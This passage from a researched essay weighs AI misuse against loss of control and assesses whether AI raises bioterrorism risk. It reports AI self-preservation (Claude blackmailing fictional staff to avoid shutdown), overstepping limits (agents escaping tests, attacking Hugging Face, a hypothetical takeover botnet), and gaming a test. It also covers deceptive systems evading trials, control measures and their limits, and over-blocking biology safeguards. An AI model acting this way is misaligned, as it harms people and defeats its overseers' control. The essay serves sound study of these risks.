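- *P*<sub>D</sub>: if either happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

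*P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

The middle term is the chance that someone gives at least one of the two dangerous instructions, assuming the two are independent. The first instruction is misuse. Perfect alignment might reduce *P*<sub>C</sub> to zero but leave *P*<sub>B</sub> unchanged, because an obedient system would also obey a murderer. Bengio's argument therefore supports worrying about superhuman ability, regardless of whose aims it serves, but only partly supports ranking misalignment above misuse.

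Bengio also suggests building systems that answer questions truthfully but have no goals of their own, and so no reason to preserve themselves. But anyone could write a program that asked such a system what to do next and carried out the answers, so Bengio thinks a safe design would also need rules to stop people from misusing it.

### Warnings from inside the AI companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public post and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out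 that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

Hubinger replied to this post, calling it correct and estimating a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a different safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

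These statements are much better evidence of what some well-informed people believe than of the true probability. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, so nobody can check it against similar cases. Other judgements vary widely. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, cites a larger survey with a median of 5–10%, depending on the wording, and an average of 15–20%. MIRI's leaders put extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

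Some critics suspect that warnings about superintelligence are marketing, since talk of terrifying power might raise a company's value. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says this could not have been the motive, having left two months before any Anthropic shares vested. That defense does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, but saying publicly that their employer has no plan to control its product would be unlikely to help sell shares.

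People can also give a high estimate of extinction risk without ranking superintelligence above other AI dangers. Coxon came closest to such a ranking by writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Days later Dario Amodei called for slower progress. Smith reports that Amodei cited an incident in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and the prospect of AI improving itself without human help, both of which concern control of AI. But Amodei had also signed June's letter about AI-derived bioweapons, and many people in the industry seem to fear both dangers without saying which should come first.

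### Objections and replies

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no desire for self-preservation unless someone programmed it to have one. He attributes people's desire to survive and dominate to their evolution among rivals, which machines did not go through. Bostrom's argument does not depend on such a desire, since a system could resist shutdown merely to finish its task. Bengio adds that someone might give a system a survival goal on purpose. The Hugging Face attack fits Bostrom's argument fairly well because, in Smith's account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Newport blames the attack on OpenAI's recklessness and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Both explanations could be true, and the attack does not show that a system would pursue a goal to the point of killing people.

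Sharadin raises a philosophical version of the objection that is harder to dismiss. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. This matters because almost any action might slightly raise the chance of success. To predict a takeover, one has to show that seizing power would serve the system's goal better than its alternatives, given the resources and effort required and the risk of failure. That is plausible if the system is certain to win, but much less so if it might lose.

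Other critics object that "superintelligence" is too vague to plan for. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) record the view that intelligence is a messy collection of task-specific tricks with no neat definition. They reply that a machine that had mastered all those tricks would still be dangerous. Bengio avoids the problem by listing the abilities that matter, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology, and argues that an AI would not have to surpass people at everything to be a threat. This answers the charge of vagueness, but the less capable the system, the less obvious it is that people would get only one attempt at controlling it.

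The last objection is that nobody can test the scenario, and Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Sceptics want a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, replies that people cannot foresee in detail what a much greater intelligence would do. A chess novice can expect to lose to a strong program without knowing what moves it will make. But the novice can rely on the record of many earlier games, and superintelligence has no such record.

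Researchers can test several of the premises, such as whether AI accelerates AI research and whether models resist correction, but they cannot safely test how a system would behave with a real chance to take over. MIRI concludes from this that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A sceptic can accept the same limit on testing and still find 90% far too confident, because a lack of tests should make people less sure of either catastrophe or safety.

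## Two views that reject the choice

Those who put misuse first and those who put superintelligence first both assume that the two dangers compete for the same money and attention. Some researchers reject the comparison because they think superintelligence is the wrong idea to plan around. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. Others take both dangers seriously but see them as one problem, because the same very capable systems could cause either. Both groups still rank some risks above others.

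### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects on society will take decades. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

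In their argument about timing, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from turning them into products, and both from people adopting those products. They accept that invention has been fast, but argue that the later stages have their own speed limits. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Safety slows adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even popular products may not change much at first. By August 2024,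 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. They also think that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious institutions. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. For superintelligence, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own model for AI research without having to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory first.

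This reply limits what the comparison with electricity can show. Slow adoption would delay job losses, but it would do little to delay an intelligence explosion inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the speed of invention hardly matters, because AI does most of its good and harm after deployment. Events in 2026 have weakened that answer, because AI did a small amount of harm during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems.

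### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence itself. They consider intelligence too vague to measure on a single scale, and think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than people working with it.

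The AI Futures Project replies that a concept can be vague in borderline cases and still be useful. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Similarly, a system far enough above human ability would be a clear case.

The distinction between capability and power matters more for control. People lose control if a system's growing capabilities give it growing power and it then uses that power against them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power anyway, so they concentrate on aligning it to use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power. Companies can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic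 cut-offs.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, and in its scenario they give humanity more time. It doubts they would work against a much more capable system, just as strong passwords and spam filters keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their employees are loyal.

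The main disagreement is over whether a system can gain power that nobody gave it. A system that is good at hacking can, at least to some extent, and the break-ins during tests are small examples. They are evidence against relying on restricted access alone, but they do not show that controls are hopeless, since better containment might have prevented them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance plays a large part in both, and they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and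 later when they found better ways to combine forecasts. The group admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since there may be little room left for improvement. AI's recent solutions to famous mathematical problems fit poorly with the essay's wider expectation that there are relatively few tasks at which AI would far outperform people. They do not settle the narrower prediction about forecasting and persuasion, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct.

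### Speculative risks and the ranking they imply

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. An estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and no measurement would remove that uncertainty.

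Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid because organisations try out new technology on small jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass these early trials by behaving well until it had power. They consider this an engineering problem, and expect better AI to make deception possible but also to help people detect it.

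The AI Futures Project disputes the line between the two kinds of risk, arguing that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions.

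That is a good argument against ignoring misalignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend ignoring it. They want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty, and they object mainly to drastic policies based on numbers that nobody can check. Their example supports this more cautious reading, since astronomers kept tracking the asteroid while its path was uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor do rank the risks. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become "far more important" than any catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project points out that some of these harms are speculative too, since nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust. Narayanan and Kapoor put misuse second. They call the risk of bioweapons real, but see bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet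 risk, because the same defences work whichever tool the terrorist uses. Catastrophic misalignment comes last, as "by far" the most speculative danger they discuss. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission because a military race is one of the more likely reasons a government would deploy AI before it is safe.

### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords. Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals would therefore also block honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences outside the model, with email filters and secure browsers to stop phishing and checks on the purchase of materials to prevent bioweapons. These defences would also give some protection against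 a misaligned system.

The alternative is nonproliferation, meaning trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It is also fragile, since one leaked model could defeat it, and it concentrates power in a few companies. They acknowledge that the opposite policy, wide access to powerful models, would make an uncontrollable system harder to contain if they are wrong about superintelligence.

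The writer Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not their account of safety. He argued that AI gains dangerous abilities that even its developers do not expect, so the government may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They clarified that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

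In the essay an intervention is extraordinary to the degree that it

- acts on anticipated harm rather than demonstrated harm
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a policy has, the more justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think cyber and biological risks currently justify the strongest measures, such as licences for releasing models. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no similarly scarce material, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

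Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent for AI in cyberattacks. These tools have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download many of them. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage in using them because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that defenders had a much harder time on the early internet, when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect the change to AI to be difficult too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids. They argue that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker uses AI.

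The cyber precedent applies poorly to biology because a vaccine takes far longer to reach everyone than a software patch does. Screening would help. Amodei supports a US federal rule requiring it, but none existed when he wrote about it in January 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments have done so little of this work because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can pressure a few AI companies. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now will face harsher and less effective choices later. This criticism is fair, but it also weakens the case against restricting AI, because if governments are unlikely to build resilience, the realistic alternative to restrictions may be very little protection of any kind.

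### The charge of negligence

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told the broadcaster CNBC on 29 September 2026 that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". According to Constantin, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Mensch said that companies need systems to contain their AI agents and that Mistral gives its customers ways to monitor theirs.

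Carelessness explains how an agent got out of a test, but not why it attacked anything afterwards. If negligence were the whole explanation, the remedy would be better engineering and perhaps lawsuits, and talk of superintelligence would only excuse the companies at fault. Mensch himself said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", which is also what worries people about misalignment. He also has a commercial interest in blaming negligence, since Mistral had no plans to slow down and he expected its next model to close much of the gap with the American companies.

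### Misuse and loss of control as one problem

Amodei made the best-known recent case for treating the dangers together in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear in one country in about 2027 and act ten times as fast as other countries. A national security adviser would ask whether this country had hostile aims of its own. If it only followed orders, the adviser would ask whether terrorists could hire some of its people or a dictator could control all of it. Even if the country were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or changes too fast for society to absorb. In this analogy, the same AI systems could lead to loss of control or misuse, depending on who directs them.

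Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague theory for proof, because real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data instead of pursuing one narrow goal. He worries instead that models are unpredictable and that some of their odd behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. In one laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after learning that it was about to be shut down. This worry doesn't depend on Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence, but it gives less reason than that theory does to expect a takeover.

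On misuse, Amodei argues that people who want to cause mass death usually lack the skill to release a plague, and that people with the skill usually have good careers and a lot to lose. A powerful AI system could supply the skill to those who have only the motive. He admits that many of them may lack the patience for a process that takes months, but considers this "very flimsy protection".

In January, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He argues that AI's growing role in building its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and he cites July's attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

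The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet. It would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports that experts think it might not be feasible. Amodei's period runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to check his claim. Even if he is right, damage on this scale would be catastrophic but not existential.

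Other critics question the motive for slowing down. Constantin quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down is "purely altruistic". Amodei writes that coordination would let companies work on safety without sacrificing commercial advantage. That gives Anthropic a reason to want its rivals to slow down too, but it doesn't affect whether a swarm could build the botnet.

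Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety link the dangers through shared causes. They divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Racing and poor organisation matter largely because they make malicious use and rogue AIs more likely. A company in a hurry may neglect security and let criminals steal a model, and may also miss signs that the model has the wrong aims. This is a good reason to study companies as well as attackers and models, though it does not show that misuse and loss of control are equally likely or bad.

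Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, extend the argument to existing AI. They hypothesize that it can raise existential risks from other sources, without any superintelligence, by changing who holds power and how reliable people's information is. For example, a society that cannot agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse. They trace possible causal paths but do not estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

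### How the two dangers are connected

The claim that misuse and loss of control are one problem combines three separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One view is that the same capabilities contribute to both dangers. This is clearest in cybersecurity, where a model that can break into a network can do so for a criminal or on its own initiative, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The overlap is smaller in biology, where the feared misuse is a chatbot teaching a novice, which a superintelligence would not need to do. Shared capabilities also do not mean that one remedy would address both dangers, since alignment alone would not stop misuse.

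Another claim is that a crisis caused by misuse would weaken the institutions needed to control AI. Amodei fears that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state, and that economic disruption could force governments to deal with the other dangers amid public anger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's work suggests that bad information could weaken institutions in a similar way. But crises can also strengthen institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how damaging computer worms led to better software testing and repair. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger, so this connection is the most speculative of the three.

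The last claim is that a misaligned system could use the same weapons as a human attacker. Amodei lists cyber operations and influence operations among the means by which AI might dominate the world, and the botnet he describes would be a cyberattack without a human attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that protecting computer networks and other critical systems would help against both human attackers and misaligned AI, but they disagree with the AI Futures Project about how much. The AI Futures Project, like Bengio, worries that the defenders' own AI systems might be unsafe, and adds that these systems might cooperate with the attackers. Amodei similarly worries that because AI companies use similar training methods, those methods may fail in many systems at once. Stronger defences would therefore probably help against agents like those of 2026, but much less against a superintelligence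 that could invent new weapons or turn the defenders' own systems against them.

People who treat the dangers as one problem still have to decide what to work on first. Amodei puts biology above cyberattacks because cyberattacks kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. He worries "substantially more" about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power than about terrorists. His essay discusses propaganda mainly as a tool of such groups and does not single out elections. The January essay does not rank loss of control against misuse. The September essay still mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but misuse is not one of its two main reasons for slowing down.

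## Does AI make bioterrorism more likely?

Bioterrorism has the largest worst case of the three main kinds of misuse, so the argument for putting misuse first depends heavily on whether AI makes bioterrorism more likely. An attacker needs the intent to cause mass harm, knowledge of how to do it, the right materials, and enough practical skill to succeed. AI has clearly made the knowledge easier to get. The evidence that it helps with practical skill is weaker. The largest public trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, and models have improved a lot since then. A chatbot cannot supply the materials, and the evidence about intent is ambiguous.

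### The record of past attacks

Non-state groups have rarely attempted biological attacks, and most attempts failed or hurt far fewer people than the attackers hoped. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food to keep local people from voting in a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists, attempted several biological attacks in the years before the Tokyo subway attack. As far as investigators could tell, those attempts killed no one. In 2001 letters containing a pathogen killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government biodefence scientist, who died before prosecutors could bring charges.

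Sceptics take this record as evidence that the work is difficult. Aum had scientists and still failed, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information alone is not enough. People who worry more about AI see attackers who lacked expertise, and they take the 2001 letters as a warning of what one expert can do. They think attacks have been rare because, as Amodei argues, few people have both the skill and the intent to kill, and that AI could change this.

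These cases are too few to show which barrier mattered most. They also provide little evidence about the worst outcome, since none of these attackers released a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### Evidence of intent

Anthropic's September 2026 report on malicious use of its models, a rare record of what people actually ask for, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that in one case the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would have made a virus more dangerous. The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic intervened voluntarily and that the law provides no comparable protection.

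David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, writes in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that there is now "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI. The evidence is clear for cyberattacks and fraud, but not for biology. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Someone planning a secret attack would also be unlikely to describe the work in a grant application.

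The cases are better evidence that useful and dangerous research can look alike, even to a company that can read the conversations. They also involved trained scientists, while much of the fear about chatbots is about people with no training.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Early studies of how much AI helps people with biology tested how well they could find information or plan laboratory work in writing. These included studies published in 2024 by OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation. A 2025 RAND study concluded that AI was further lowering the barriers to acquiring and using dangerous pathogens, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Biotech capability questions*. But a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. A few researchers then ran small pilots in real laboratories. One pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological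 laboratory* (2025), compared people who had ChatGPT and the internet with people who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. Of these participants, 76, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

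Hong and colleagues decided before the trial began that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only four people with AI and five without it did.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
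| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Core set, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | – |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | – |

A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better. *P* is the probability of seeing an advantage at least that large if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05.

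The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but it didn't rule out a large one. The interval in the first row is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, which is why the interval is so wide. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

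The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and completed the easiest core task about six days sooner. The significant result for regular attenders deserves some caution, because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes and excluding dropouts makes the two groups less comparable. Partial progress is probably more informative, since so few people finished. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

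The last two rows of the table come from a statistical model that pools results from all the tasks. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. Because Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, it suggests a benefit but doesn't confirm one. The upper limit of its estimate still makes it unlikely that these AI models tripled an average novice's chance of success.

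However, bioterrorism depends on unusual people, whose results can be obscured in an average. If AI raised the share of determined novices who could succeed from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the number of dangerous people would increase fivefold, but a trial with 153 participants would almost certainly not detect the change.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. But participants could use AI only during sessions and had little practice in getting good answers from it, which made the trial harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also can't show what trained biologists could do with AI, or what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

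### Why written tests give a different answer

AI already scores higher than specialists on written tests. The best-known one is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that AI systems outperform 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities.

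AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also done four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

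This result differs from the laboratory trial partly because handling equipment and judging whether an experiment looks right are hard to learn from text. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

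Experts also write the questions in written tests, and they know the right terms and include the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices evidently weren't using the models to their full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image. But participants who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task, so encouraging novices to use it more probably wouldn't be enough.

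The models also frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to an analysis of their conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, working with RAND (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The paper reports that models from 2026 are more accurate, which makes the trial less reassuring. Better advice would help novices only a little if they failed because of poor manual skills, but it might help a lot if they failed because of bad advice. Only another trial could show how much, because greater accuracy doesn't by itself show that novices would do better in the lab.

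*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, goes further and calls inexperience in the laboratory a weak form of protection. Hong and colleagues' results support this on one point, since more than half of the participants without AI completed a task that the organisers had expected to be difficult without hands-on teaching. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core set of tasks, even with a laboratory provided, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle for most participants.

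Machines may eventually do more of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner concludes that such laboratories could reduce the skill users need, but that this one does not show a novice could do dangerous work.

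### Where developers draw the line

AI companies can't wait for the results of an eight-week trial every time they release a model, so they rely mostly on quicker tests and expert judgement. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in some detail. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic defines them by who would benefit:

- A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
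- A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to its *System Card* of 22 September 2026. The company admits that it is hard to tell whether a model has reached CB-1, and it assumes that its recent models have because the consequences of being wrong would be serious. The classification is therefore a precaution and doesn't show that novices can now make weapons.

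Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would provide significant uplift (*System card*, 2025). Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to models from the same series without the safety filters, and the results showed no significant benefit. Anthropic may have been too cautious about Claude Opus 4, but the trial was too small to prove it.

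For the higher threshold, Anthropic relies on experts who try to use the model for dangerous purposes and then rate how much it helped. Biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it would save an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The company found that Mythos 5.1 produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch. Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses. AI might help experts more than novices, plausibly because experts can catch its mistakes.

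In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, described the CB-2 decision as "much less clear" than earlier ones. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, even though that threshold is meant to cover such attackers.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to develop scientific proposals. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no proposal has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging whether an idea was new.

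Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with the decision but has doubts about the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement is not enough, without saying what score would be. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and is "not convinced" that these tests will reveal the change in advance. This is a serious problem for an approach that depends on those weaknesses, because a model that seems safe for lack of one crucial ability can gain it from a better tool or a cleverer user after testing.

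Other outsiders have reached similar conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but objects that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that an all-or-nothing threshold favours the answer "not crossed", because one missing ability can justify it. Intermediate levels would require a company to act on partial evidence.

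OpenAI let outsiders test its latest model for biological risks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. So far, the newest models from two companies show no sign of a sudden change.

The thresholds also describe what a model could do without restrictions, whereas most people can use only a restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards can also affect people asking harmless questions. In August, Anthropic changed its filters so that they sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to its *Improving Fable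 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Many of the questions previously diverted were about everyday health and education.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, so the available estimates rely on judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

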